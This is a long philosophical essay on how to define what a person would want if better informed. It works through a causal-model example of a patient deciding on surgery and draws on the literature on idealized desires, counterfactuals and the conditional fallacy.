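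*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, by Heckerman and Shachter, explains why it isn't enough to treat do(B = 20%) as an idealization and stipulate that it affects nothing else directly. Pearl's framework takes for granted the *atomic* intervention, which forces one variable to a value and affects the others only through it. Heckerman and Shachter imagine modelling whether a man considers himself wealthy and whether he is happy. We give him a large sum of stolen money and tell him that it is stolen. This is an atomic intervention on his belief that he is wealthy if he doesn't care where money comes from, but most people do care, so the theft would usually affect his happiness directly. We therefore need to know what causes his happiness before we can say whether our intervention was atomic, although atomic interventions were supposed to help us define causes.

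The remedy is to define a direct intervention in terms of choices and outcomes. Roughly, a decision intervenes directly on a variable if it can change that variable and if, whatever the state of the world, any two options that give the variable the same value also give everything else the same values. Paying a patient a little to take a drug may meet this condition, but a large payment may not, because the patient could spend it on better health care. Giving him the drug secretly meets the condition if the drug works chemically, but not if it works only as a placebo. For Ana, this is the same test as comparing the leaflet with the conversation. Any two ways of bringing her to a belief of 20% must lead to the same choice, and they probably don't.

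This doesn't make do(B = 20%) meaningless. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, defends the view that beliefs and desires are real causes in the interventionist sense, and Heckerman and Shachter don't require that anyone be able to carry out the decisions in their definition. But the modeller must list the side effects and say what to do about each one. For example, we could add a variable T for Ana's trust in the surgeon's skill and calculate

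C under do(I = 1, T = T₀), where T₀ is the trust she would have had if nobody had told her.

This is a *nested* counterfactual, because it sets one variable to the value it would have had under a different intervention. It removes the side effect and returns the answer to 25%. Whether we should remove the side effect depends on why the leaflet was wrong. If a wrong leaflet is a sign of careless surgery, Ana's new doubt is part of being better informed. If the printer made the mistake, her doubt is a new false belief, and an idealization that keeps it only replaces one error with another.

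### Different ways to tell the truth

Even an intervention on the right variable can be ambiguous. A standard example is total cholesterol, which is mostly the sum of LDL, usually thought to promote heart disease, and HDL, usually thought to protect against it. The effect of lowering a patient's total cholesterol by 20 points therefore depends on which kind falls. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how obesity affects lifespan. People can lose the same amount of weight by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking, and nobody expects these to affect lifespan equally.

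Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, conclude that a causal claim must name the decision that brings the change about. Someone might believe, for example, that altering a person's chromosomes at conception would change their risk of breast cancer, but that an operation at birth to change sex would not. Heckerman and Shachter point out an advantage of this approach, which is that a decision maker needs causal explanations only for the correlations that matter to the options at hand.

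"Better informed" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that each of these statements about Ana's operation is true, and that she believes whichever one she hears and applies it to herself:

| What Ana hears | Her belief | She has surgery if W is below | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate for all patients | 20% | 50 | 25% |
| The rate for patients of her age | 10% | 100 | 50% |
| The rate at the worst hospital | 40% | 25 | 12.5% |

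Ana's values are the same in every row, but the probability that an informed Ana would have the surgery varies by a factor of four. A study of informed patients would not show which row is right. Suppose that among informed patients with the same range of W as Ana, half heard the overall rate, 30% heard the rate for their age group and 20% read a newspaper story about the worst hospital. The study would find that 30% of these patients had surgery. That figure doesn't match the probability of surgery under any of the three messages, and it would change if the newspaper stopped printing the story.

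One response is to follow Heckerman and Shachter and stop speaking of a single informed want. Ana would then have one volition relative to the leaflet and another relative to the newspaper. This is precise, but anyone who wants to act on her volition still has to choose which of the two to act on.

A better response is to ask which figure is most accurate for Ana. The worst hospital's rate is true, but it would give her a false belief unless she is having her operation there. The 50% rate for her age group seems a better answer than the overall rate of 25%, because it accounts for her age. But her surgeon's record, her weight, her heart and the skill of whoever is on duty that night also matter, and accounting for each of these would give a different rate.

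### Where full information stops

If we keep telling Ana relevant facts about herself, we eventually have to tell her whether she will have the complication. Suppose that this is already settled, though nobody knows it, and that she is one of the patients with a 20% risk. If she knew she would not have the complication, she would choose surgery whatever her W. If she knew she would have it, she would choose surgery only if her W was below 10, which has a probability of 5%. So the probability that a fully informed Ana would choose surgery is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 5%, or 81%, compared with 25% when she knew only the rate.

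The surgeon shouldn't take the 81% as advice. If Ana's W is 120, her fully informed self would most likely choose surgery, because most operations go well. But surgery gives her 10 if it goes well and 10 − 120 = −110 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−110) = −14, so she would be foolish to accept. The mistake was to ask which option the fully informed Ana would probably pick and ignore how much she would want each one. If the definition outputs the strength of her wants, using full information doesn't lead to this mistake, because averaging over what we don't know gives −14, the same as 10 − 120 × 20%.

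Most philosophers who appeal to informed wants require much less than this. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Williams's condition is not enough in Ana's case, because removing her belief in the 5% figure doesn't determine what she would believe instead, and she can't decide without an estimate.

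Lewis's condition concerns vividness. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives but is still inclined to buy a grand piano. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would want to give the money away. Similarly, Ana may believe the right rate but have no idea what living with the complication is like. Spending an afternoon with someone who has it would leave B at 20% but could still change her mind. In a model where W stands only for her values, this would look like a change of values. But part of W may be a belief about how bad the complication is, and correcting that belief is as legitimate as correcting B. The modeller would need a separate variable for it. Both options also have to be made vivid. An idealization in which Ana meets a patient with the complication,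 but not one who refused the operation and regrets it, would give her a distorted picture even though the information was accurate.

The order in which Ana learns things can also matter. Suppose she hears both the 10% and the 40%, and gives whichever figure comes first twice the weight of the other. If the 10% comes first, she settles on 20% and has the operation with a probability of 25%. If the 40% comes first, she settles on 30% and has it with a probability of 17%. Setting her belief directly avoids this problem, since a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same estimate from the same evidence in either order. Order effects are harder to avoid when experiences shape what a person cares about. For example, someone who reads a certain novel first might never see the appeal of the next one.

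Some knowledge can't be combined in one mind. Sobel had argued that nobody could compare all her possible first kisses from experience, because after a few of them she could no longer experience another as a first kiss. Likewise, an Ana who had lived through every possible result of the operation would not be in the position of someone facing it for the first time. Carlsmith also doubts that full information suits creatures like us. He pictures his fully informed self as having a brain the size of a galaxy and wanting to fill the world with something he can't understand, and he can't tell whether it understands more than he does or has gone wrong.

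### What else would have been different

Even after we settle on the rate of 20% and on Ana's belief in it, "if Ana had known" leaves open which other facts about her world to change. People use at least four rules to choose those facts, and the rules lead to different answers.

On the *causal* rule, which is Pearl's, we replace one equation and keep Ana's background factors. This is the rule that gave 25%.

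Under the *evidential* rule, we treat "Ana knew the rate" as something we have learned and draw inferences from it without cutting any links. If we also keep the fact that she consented, we infer that her W is below 50 and that she wanted the surgery knowing the risk. The probability is then 100%, as it would be for any choice anyone has made, so information could never overturn a decision. We can avoid this by setting her consent aside, but then we are asking about informed patients in general, and the answer is the population's 12.5%.

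Lewis's *closest-world* rule uses the world most like ours in which Ana knew the rate. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) relates this to Pearl's approach, citing an earlier result of Halpern's that causal models without loops correspond to a particular class of closest-world models. So the rule can reproduce the 25% if the closest world keeps Ana's background factors and breaks as little as possible, but other measures of closeness give different results.

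For instance, suppose we intervene on the message and count the facts that differ from the actual world. If Ana's W is 50 or more and she hears the surgeon correctly, three facts differ, namely what the surgeon said, what she believes and what she chooses. If she mishears, the only two differences are what the surgeon said and how well she heard it. So the closest world is again one in which she mishears and has the operation. If her W is below 50, she has the operation either way, so the probability that she has it is 100%.

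The *closest-model* rule is for false beliefs that are tied to much of a person's other knowledge. Suppose Ana is a retired nurse who assisted at hundreds of these operations and rarely saw a complication. If we set her belief to 20% and leave her memories alone, her new belief contradicts her own experience. Under this rule, we ask instead about a similar person without her expertise. The answer is 25% again if that person has Ana's W, but 12.5% if she is a generic patient. The modeller therefore has to say which of Ana's characteristics to carry over, and if we carry over only a few, we are no longer asking about Ana.

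In the nurse's case, it may be better to tell her more. Perhaps complications usually appear after patients have gone home, so she never saw them. Knowing this would reconcile the 20% with her memories, and she could be informed without becoming a different person.

### Changing the past that kept her ignorant

The backtracking reading changes the background factors and keeps the equations, so we ask how Ana would have *come* to know the rate. The closest-world approach can lead to backtracking if the closest world is allowed to have different background factors from ours. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. On the usual reading, Suzy's rock would still have broken the bottle if Billy hadn't thrown. But if neither of them throws in the closest world where Billy doesn't, the bottle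 would have survived.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gave what they believe is the first general mathematical account of such counterfactuals. Their example has three variables:

- X = U_X
- Y = X + U_Y
- Z = X + Y + U_Z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors U_X, U_Y and U_Z must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? If we intervene on Y, X stays at 1 and Z is 3. If we backtrack, we attribute the larger Y to different background factors. U_Y may have been 2, which again gives Z = 3. U_X may have been 2, which gives X = 2 and Z = 4. Or both may have been 1.5, which gives Z = 3.5. There are infinitely many solutions, so von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over the alternative background factors given the actual ones. It usually favours alternatives close to the actual values, and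 different distributions can give different answers.

The same thing happens to Ana. When only patients with a W above 200 looked up the true rate, and nobody learned it any other way, backtracking made her certain to decline. Suppose the surgeon also happens to mention the rate to some patients. If we imagine that Ana learned it this way, she keeps her own W and has a 25% probability of having the surgery. If we give equal weight to her being told and her looking it up, the probability is 12.5%. Those weights aren't in Ana's model, so we have to choose them by judging which alternative past is closer to hers.

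A second result in the same paper is more damaging to defining volition by backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking answers whenever they assign the same values to all the variables for every setting of the background factors, even if the causes run in opposite directions. For example, one patient may consent to an operation because she thinks the risk is low, while another decides to have it and then persuades herself that the risk is low. Their beliefs and choices may match exactly. On the backtracking reading, both would have declined if they had believed that the risk was high. If we intervene on the belief, the first patient declines and the second still goes ahead. The intervention gives the right answer, because the second patient's decision did not depend on her mistaken belief.

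Backtracking can also fail to give any answer, if the model's equations rule out the antecedent. This matters for volition because nobody could have had some of the most useful information, such as the result of an unfinished trial. An intervention can still change the model so that Ana knows it.

Backtracking has good uses. Von Kügelgen and colleagues want both backtracking and interventional counterfactuals, for different tasks, and they cite evidence that people backtrack more when asked about a counterfactual's causes than when asked about its effects. They think interventions are right when somebody brings about the change from outside, for example when a bank tells an applicant to raise her income to get a loan. Informing Ana is a change of this kind.

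| Rule | Probability that Ana would have surgery |
|---|---|
| Causal | 25% |
| Evidential, keeping her consent | 100% |
| Evidential, ignoring her consent | 12.5% |
| Closest world, same background factors | 25% |
| Closest world, fewest changed facts (some patients mishear) | 100% |
| Closest model, keeping her W | 25% |
| Closest model, generic patient | 12.5% |
| Backtracking (anxious patients look up the rate) | 0% to 25% |

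The evidential answers and the closest-world answer that relies on mishearing seem to be mistakes rather than rival accounts of Ana's volition. In every row that gives 25%, the modeller has kept Ana's values and given her a true belief, as the causal rule does directly.

### Why use informed wants at all

So far the modeller has chosen interventions partly because their results look sensible. The philosopher David Enoch argued in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?" that this is the problem with appealing to informed wants. His targets include subjectivists about well-being, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, and not the other way round. Sobel sets out the argument in detail so that he can reply to it.

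Enoch uses the example of a watch to question why subjectivists correct a person's wants. We check a watch's battery before trusting it because there is a correct time, and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. If the watch made it whatever time it showed, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to check the battery. Subjectivists say that a person's wants make things good for her, yet they correct those wants first. If they do so because better-informed wants are more reliable guides to what is good, they have admitted that something was good before anyone wanted it.

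Enoch also considers the answer that informed wants fit our judgements about what is good for people better than actual wants do. He replies that many theories could be made to fit, and that a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Another answer is that we already try to imagine our options more fully when we are unsure what to do. He thinks this habit reflects a belief in independent facts about value, which subjectivists reject. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary ideas about value is in a better position. Sobel points out that several of the best-known defenders of informed wants, including Railton, openly proposed such revisions.

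Sobel answers that information gives a person an accurate picture of what she is choosing. He compares it to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleans the taster's palate between flavours, makes sure that she is equally hungry each time and varies the order. These precautions let her react to the flavour itself rather than to, say, leftover toothpaste, and they don't assume that one flavour is really the best. Similarly, a want based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a want for the thing itself. Ana, for example, consented to an operation with a 5% risk, but no operation with that risk is on offer.

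This seems right as far as B is concerned. Enoch's watch example supports correcting B, because there is a complication rate, whatever Ana believes about it, and her estimate is supposed to match it. Correcting her estimate doesn't require any independent fact about whether surgery is good for her. The remaining challenge from Enoch is to explain why her underlying values should count for more than her actual choice. Donald Hubin had proposed counting only what people actually want for its own sake and using information to find the means to it, which is close to what Ana's model does. Enoch replied that this restriction needs a justification just as much as idealization does.

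He also thinks that subjectivists should prefer actual wants by default. They hold that a person's good has to engage her, and he argues that only her actual wants can guarantee this. Sobel answers that people don't normally feel alienated from the wants they would have if they knew more. We ask locals where to eat, and it would be very strange to refuse to ask for fear of acquiring wants that were not really our own. Actual wants don't guarantee against alienation either, since they include wants that the person disowns, such as Ana's dread of hospitals. This is a good reply to the argument for the default, but it did not satisfy Enoch, who responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

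Sobel's answer also helps us choose between versions. It excludes the worst hospital's rate, which gives Ana a false picture of her own operation, and it favours the rate for her age group over the overall rate. It also counts against any procedure whose result depends on which figure Ana hears first. But a completely accurate picture of her operation would include how it turns out, and that leads back to the 81%. A theory of what is good for Ana might accept this, because if the operation is going to go well, perhaps it is good for her whatever the odds were. But a surgeon who wants to respect her wishes has to work with the odds. Ana's case supports the philosopher Dale Dorsey's complaint that critics and defenders alike overlook how different the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can be.

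Sobel notes that a test like the ice-cream one can be run double-blind, so that nobody, including its designer, can steer it towards a preferred answer. A modeller could adopt a similar safeguard by writing down the target, the message and the counterfactual rule before calculating what Ana would want. If he revises them only when the answer surprises him, Enoch's accusation of rigging is fair.

### Whether any way of informing someone is privileged

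Carlsmith uses the term *idealizing subjectivism* for the view that an idealized version of you determines what is valuable for you. He says this view has been something like his best guess, but argues that it can't supply a single authoritative standard. He imagines Clippy, a robot whose design includes a slot holding the instruction to maximize paperclips. We could easily make Clippy better informed without changing its values, because we could check the slot. But we could also read its values from the slot, so we wouldn't need to idealize it to learn them. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and the idealization is supposed to produce the coherent values that we could otherwise have looked up in a slot. So we can't choose an idealization procedure by checking that it leaves those values unchanged.

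He considers three ways of choosing the intervention. One is to specify it without consulting the person, for example by giving everybody full information. But full information isn't enough to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. If we also require her to be calm, empathetic or free from bias, we are making a value judgement, and we can't establish from the facts alone that being calm is better than being excited.

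We could instead use the person's own present views about how to form her values, as June Ku's definition does by appealing to a person's higher-order standards. Carlsmith objects that people can be as divided about how to form their values as about anything else, that it isn't obvious why a want about wants should overrule an ordinary one, and that people's views about this might be mistaken. Suppose the only person Ana trusts about medical matters is her sister, who had the operation without any trouble and thinks the risk is tiny. If Ana's present standards determine how she becomes informed, she asks her sister and goes on believing the risk is 5%.

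Or we might use the standards that Ana would have after idealization. This is circular unless we say which idealization we mean. We could require that she would approve of the procedure after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks this is too easy to satisfy, since successful brainwashing would make her approve of the brainwashing. Much milder procedures can also lead people to approve of them. Ana may feel after reading the leaflet that she should decide calmly from the statistics, but after an afternoon with someone who has the complication, she may feel that nobody who has only read a leaflet really understands.

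These arguments are persuasive about a whole person's values over a whole life, but much less so about Ana's operation. Carlsmith accepts that someone who already values a thing can make mistakes about how to get it. Ana's model comes close to giving her a slot, because W is separate from B and intervening on B doesn't change W. If a person's beliefs and values can be separated like this, what remains is mostly to choose which facts are relevant and how accurate they are, and some choices are better than others. If they can't be separated, "better informed" may have no single meaning, and a precise causal model would only hide the fact that somebody chose one. Most important decisions probably fall between these two cases.

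### Accepting only answers that agree

If no single intervention is privileged, we could use many and accept only the answers on which they agree. Carlsmith discusses a similar hope that different procedures might converge, or at least give some of the same answers. For instance, he thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if those selves disagree about other things.

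We can work out what this rule gives for the three messages. If Ana's W is below 25, she has the surgery whichever one she hears. If it is 100 or more, she refuses whichever one she hears. In between, her choice depends on the message. Given her consent, the probabilities are:

- 12.5% that all three messages lead to surgery
- 50% that all three lead to refusal
- 37.5% that they disagree, in which case the rule gives no answer

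This rule is appealing because its results don't depend on an arbitrary choice of message. One limitation is that somebody still has to decide which interventions to include. Head injuries and brainwashing should obviously be excluded, but the newspaper story about the worst hospital is a harder case. If we exclude it as misleading, the probability of agreed surgery rises from 12.5% to 25%, and the probability of disagreement falls to 25%.

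Second, each added intervention can only remove answers. If we include the Ana who knows exactly how her operation will turn out, and it will go well, no value of W leads to agreement on refusal. If we include every conceivable way of being informed, the informed versions of a person will probably agree on very little.

Third, agreement between interventions is weak evidence if they share the same fault. Three leaflets that frighten Ana in the same way could all lead her to refuse, and their agreement would show only the effect of that fear. It is better to include interventions likely to go wrong in different ways, such as a table of figures, a talk with a doctor from another hospital and meetings with several former patients.

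With these limits, agreement looks like a sensible condition for acting on somebody's behalf without asking her. It works less well as a definition of her good, since a theory of what is good for Ana should also cover the 37.5%. Sometimes a fact can settle such a case. If her W is 60, she would have the surgery at the 10% rate for her age and refuse it at the overall rate of 20%. Her surgeon can find out whether age makes that difference for a patient with her medical history, which may show which figure describes her risk.

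## Deciding how far the person may change under idealization

So far, informing Ana has changed her beliefs but not her values. Real information often changes both. Suppose the complication leaves patients with stiff fingers, and Ana plays the violin. Along with the true rate, the surgeon gives her interviews in which former patients describe how they adapted. Some play again, and others have stopped missing music and taken up something else. After reading the interviews, Ana minds the prospect of stiff fingers less, and her W falls to 0.4 times its earlier value. The model now has an arrow from I to W as well as the one from I to B.

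If the definition uses Ana's new values, she has the surgery when 0.4 × W × 20% is below 10, where W is the weight she started with. That requires a W below 125, which has a probability of 62.5% given her consent. If the definition keeps her old values, the cut-off stays at 50 and the probability at 25%. The two definitions give different results only if W is between 50 and 125. If W is 120, for example, Ana expects a harm of 24 by her old values and 9.6 by her new ones, so she has the surgery only if the definition uses her new values.

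Both readings are exact counterfactuals:

- *Values held fixed:* C under do(I = 1, W = W₀), where W₀ is the weight Ana would have if nobody had informed her.
- *Values allowed to move:* C under do(I = 1), with W free to respond.

The first is nested, like the earlier calculation that kept Ana's trust in her surgeon at its old level.

Researchers who study how a cause works distinguish its total effect from its direct effect, which is the part that bypasses some intermediate variable. Uninformed, Ana is certain to consent. The total effect of informing her is to lower the probability of surgery by 37.5 points, from 100% to 62.5%. The direct effect, bypassing her values, is to lower it by 75 points, to 25%. We can't get the direct effect by measuring what the interviews do on their own and subtracting that from the total. On their own they do nothing, because while Ana believes the 5% she consents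 with or without them. Once she believes the 20%, they raise the probability from 25% to 62.5%. The effects through belief and through value aren't additive because her decision depends on B multiplied by W.

### Which wants should stay the same

The case for holding values fixed is that information can change people in ways that have nothing to do with reasons. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) and the discussion below it include the example of someone who would gain a basic desire to count blades of grass if he learned all the facts about snails. The post's author thinks this would only reveal a bug in his psychology, and would not show that counting grass had been good for him all along.

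But freezing W as a single number holds too much fixed, since some of what Ana minds depends on what she believes. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, distinguishes two kinds of desire. *Motivated* desires rest on other desires through reasoning, as when someone wants to catch the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there. *Unmotivated* desires, such as a longing for the beach that she wakes up with, do not. Tubert would hold the unmotivated desires constant and let the motivated ones change with the facts.

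In a causal model, this means replacing W with an equation that derives it from more basic wants and from beliefs, and holding only the basic wants fixed. Suppose Ana minds stiff fingers mainly because she loves playing and thinks she would never play again. From the interviews she learns that many patients do play again, which multiplies W by 0.8. The interviews also make her care less about music, which multiplies W by 0.5. Together these give the factor of 0.4. Tubert's rule keeps the first change and blocks the second. Ana then has surgery if her original W was below 62.5, which has a probability of about 31%.

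This rule seems the best default for an idealization that is only supposed to inform. It goes wrong when the person would rather not have one of their basic wants. If Ana's dread of hospitals doesn't rest on any other desire, the rule preserves it, even though she thinks it is silly. Philosophers disagree about whether such wants are open to rational criticism. Michael Smith, who developed Railton's idea of an informed advisor in the 1990s, gave an answer in *The Moral Problem*. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) considers that answer wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

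The case for letting values change is that people discover what matters to them partly by learning about the world. Someone who has never met a reflective person may have no desire to live reflectively, and a definition that held all his basic desires fixed could never imply that he would want to. According to the same blog post, Railton allows the informed self to have new basic desires. He also suggests, in a passage the post quotes, that new information can engage a person only by drawing on some sentiment he already has. On that view, a person can gain new basic desires that still grow out of what he already cares about.

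The danger is that people can get used to almost anything, and the better Ana was at adapting to a loss, the less her volition would protect her from it. For example, if the interviews multiplied W by 0.25 instead of 0.4, every Ana who consented at 5% would also consent at 20%.

### The conditional fallacy and the second opinion

The conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978, is a problem even if Ana's values don't change. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, illustrates it with an old definition of ability, on which a person is able to do whatever she would succeed in doing if she chose to. Someone attacked on a dark street may be too frightened even to consider screaming. The definition wrongly counts her as able to scream, because she would succeed if she chose to. But she could make that choice only if she were free of the fear that paralyses her.

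Defining a person's good as what she would choose if informed removes her ignorance in the same way. Suppose Ana has no interviews to read and a W of 120, but can get a second opinion before she signs. She would learn the true rate from it, but lose 1 on the scale on which the operation is worth 10. If she doesn't get it, she consents to an operation that is worth −14 to her at the true rate, as before. If she gets it, she declines and loses only the 1, so she has a good reason to get it. If she already knew the rate, she would never get a second opinion, whatever her W, because she would learn nothing from it. So if what is good for Ana is what her informed self would choose for herself, second opinions are never good for her.

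Railton's remedy is to have the informed self judge on the actual self's behalf, as Lonnie-Plus does for Lonnie. In the terms of a causal model, the informed self supplies the values and the true probabilities, and the uninformed self supplies the situation. Let S = 1 if Ana gets a second opinion and S = 0 if she doesn't. The advisor reading recommends the s that maximizes

E[ U(Y(I = 0, S = s); W₁) ]

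Here Y(I = 0, S = s) is what happens to the uninformed Ana under each option, including whatever she then decides. U is how good that result is for someone with the informed self's weight W₁, and the expectation uses the true complication rate. For a W of 120 the results are:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Informed Ana, choosing for herself | 0 (she declines) | −1 |
| Informed Ana, judging for the uninformed Ana | −14 (Ana consents) | −1 |

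The advisor recommends the second opinion whenever W is above 55, which has a probability of 72.5%. (Between 50 and 55 the operation is a bad bet, but not bad enough to justify the fee.)

The reading also works for an example of Sobel's, which Robertson discusses, about a food so peculiar that anyone who has tasted it is glad they did but never wants to taste it again. An informed self who has tasted it doesn't want any, but can still recommend that her actual self try some.

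The advisor reading doesn't settle whether the person's values may change. If Ana's informed self has also read the interviews, her W₁ is 48. Surgery at the true rate is then worth 10 − 9.6 = 0.4, so her informed self would tell the uninformed Ana to go ahead without a second opinion. To hold values fixed, the modeller uses W₀ instead of W₁ in the formula.

A simpler remedy would be to inform the person less. Robertson doubts that an advisor always has to be fully informed, since it may be enough to know that the person is ignorant of something. If Ana learned only that the leaflet was unreliable, she would want a second opinion for herself. The philosopher Kate Manne takes a similar approach in a theory that ties a person's reasons to what they would be motivated to do after talking with an ideal advisor. If a man is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin, the advisor can tell him only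 that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks, and he will want to find out what it does hold.

Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, accepts that reply for the man with the glass but gives cases where even the shortest talk with the advisor would change what the person wants. Ms. Introvert is lonely and should ring an old friend who is in town, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. After a word with the advisor, she no longer wants to ring anyone. Robertson's own example is Emma, who can't reason soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes endless agony in anyone who can reason soundly about even one thing. Emma should take it, yet no version of her who could work this out would want the pill for herself. An advisor who stays outside the situation can want Ms. Introvert to make the call and Emma to take the pill, which makes it worth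 separating the two selves.

### Whether advice repeats the mistake

The separation is incomplete. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports a counterexample from a classroom discussion. A man's strongest desire is never to decline mentally, and he would rather die than become stupider. His idealized self shares this desire but is far cleverer. The actual man has not declined at all, but when his idealized self is asked what he would want if he were in the actual man's condition, he sees a terrible decline and answers that he would want to die.

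The philosopher Liz Harman suggested two repairs. One is to read the desire as being about the actual man, so that the idealized self wants only not to be stupider than the actual man is. The other is to have the idealized self suppose that he *is* the actual man and always has been, rather than imagining that he becomes that man. In a causal model, the man's past ability is a variable in U, and both repairs amount to taking its value from the actual world. The advisor reading doesn't do this automatically, so the modeller has to specify whether the value of each term in U comes from the actual self or the idealized one.

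The moral philosopher R. M. Hare raised the general difficulty when he asked whether someone's likes and dislikes are part of the shoes we step into. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) uses it to object to Railton. An informed self who has tasted many fine wines knows that they would be wasted on his actual self, so he has to adjust his own wants before he gives advice. Railton doesn't say by what standard he should adjust them. Being informed also doesn't make him kind. If he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he was perverse, not that hard work was good for his actual self. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

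The formula avoids part of this objection because it applies a weight to the actual Ana's results and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. But it leaves open which weight to apply, which is Shemmer's question. Suikkanen (2019), in *The advice models of happiness*, faces a version of that question in a theory on which a person is happy if an idealized self would judge that her life fits a plan made for her. Suikkanen answers that the idealized self builds the plan from the actual person's deepest cares. This is a good answer, and it makes the advisor less important, because once the actual person supplies the basic wants, the advisor contributes true beliefs and sound reasoning, and values held fixed with Tubert's rule already included those. Suikkanen leaves open what to do when a person's deepest cares change over time.

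Some of the actual person's traits are faults, and it isn't obvious whether the advisor should work around them. In a much-discussed example, a squash player has lost badly and is so angry that she would hit her opponent if she went to shake hands. The idealized player would shake hands. Smith and Tubert say that the actual player should walk off the court, since advice has to take account of what a person is capable of, and nobody would advise a friend to fly to work by flapping her arms. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, replies that the player still has a reason to shake hands, and that her anger is an obstacle to remove. Southwood calls giving in too much to people's actual failings the *concessional fallacy*. An advisor who treats Ana's dread of hospitals as part of her circumstances would tell her to decline the operation, while one who treats it as an obstacle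 would tell her to get help with the dread and go ahead.

Another objection is that advice may not motivate the person it is for. *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) argues that the advisor reading connects reasons to advice but not to motivation. In a later example of Johnson's, a man wakes up convinced that he is James Bond. His sane self would tell him to see a doctor, but nothing can persuade him that he needs one. Tubert answers that an advisor who starts from the person's own basic wants and abilities will recommend only things that could motivate him. Sušnik accepts that if the man has no way of discovering his delusion, he has no reason to see a doctor. That may be right about reasons, but it is hard to believe as an account of the man's good. A definition of volition doesn't need that conclusion, because his family can act on what his sane self would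 want for him.

### Whether one informed self is possible

All of this assumes that a single informed self could exist. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, the argument starts from two claims: some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias, as with first kisses. Sobel therefore considers an informed self who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad.

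Two further objections concern the informed self's verdict. It might change as her outlook changes, so that her advice on Friday conflicts with her advice on Monday. She might also see her actual self's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by considering personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either fully, she has to be a certain kind of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that predicting what one will do is, with some provisos, incompatible with rationally deliberating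 about it, so a being who knew everything could not deliberate at all.

These arguments are strongest against literally full information. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that a fully informed advisor is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. Norlin also points out that the arguments don't apply to accounts that require a person to know only what she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey by the LessWrong writer gwern of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, describes two other responses. Stephen Campbell compares lives in pairs and accepts a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that a judge has to take up the viewpoint of a life, because facts about the life may be enough to evaluate it.

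A third reply replaces the single idealized self with many. crazy88 and a co-author propose simulating versions of a person who have had different experiences, and letting them vote and bargain. They think this avoids the amnesia objections and the conflict between voices, though perhaps not the "better off dead" objection. No version could compare her own life with all the others, which might be a decisive objection to a theory of what a person's good *is* but acceptable in a method for estimating it.

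A causal model suits this reply because it can evaluate the possible lives one at a time, so nobody has to hold them all in mind. But it then returns several weights instead of one. Suppose Ana's W is 120 now and would be 48 after living with the complication. If we average the two, surgery is chosen only when the later value counts for more than 97% of the average, because the average has to fall below 50. If each version of Ana votes instead, surgery is chosen once most of them have adapted. We therefore no longer need to imagine an impossible mind, but we do need to choose how to combine the versions' preferences, and that choice can decide the answer.

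### Whether the informed self has authority

In her other argument, Rosati grants that the informed self could exist and asks why the actual person should care what that self wants. The informed self, acting as an advisor, needs empathy to know how it feels when a friend bluntly lists one's faults. A person without empathy may then find that her advisor cares about things she doesn't. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want her to. Shemmer notes that Rosati doesn't require the informed self and the actual person to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better-informed view.

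That condition separates two cases in the violin example. Ana wanted to know what the complication would do to her life, so the finding that many patients play again answers her own question. But none of her concerns gave her a reason to become someone who no longer cares about music. The condition therefore draws much the same line as Tubert's rule, though for a different reason.

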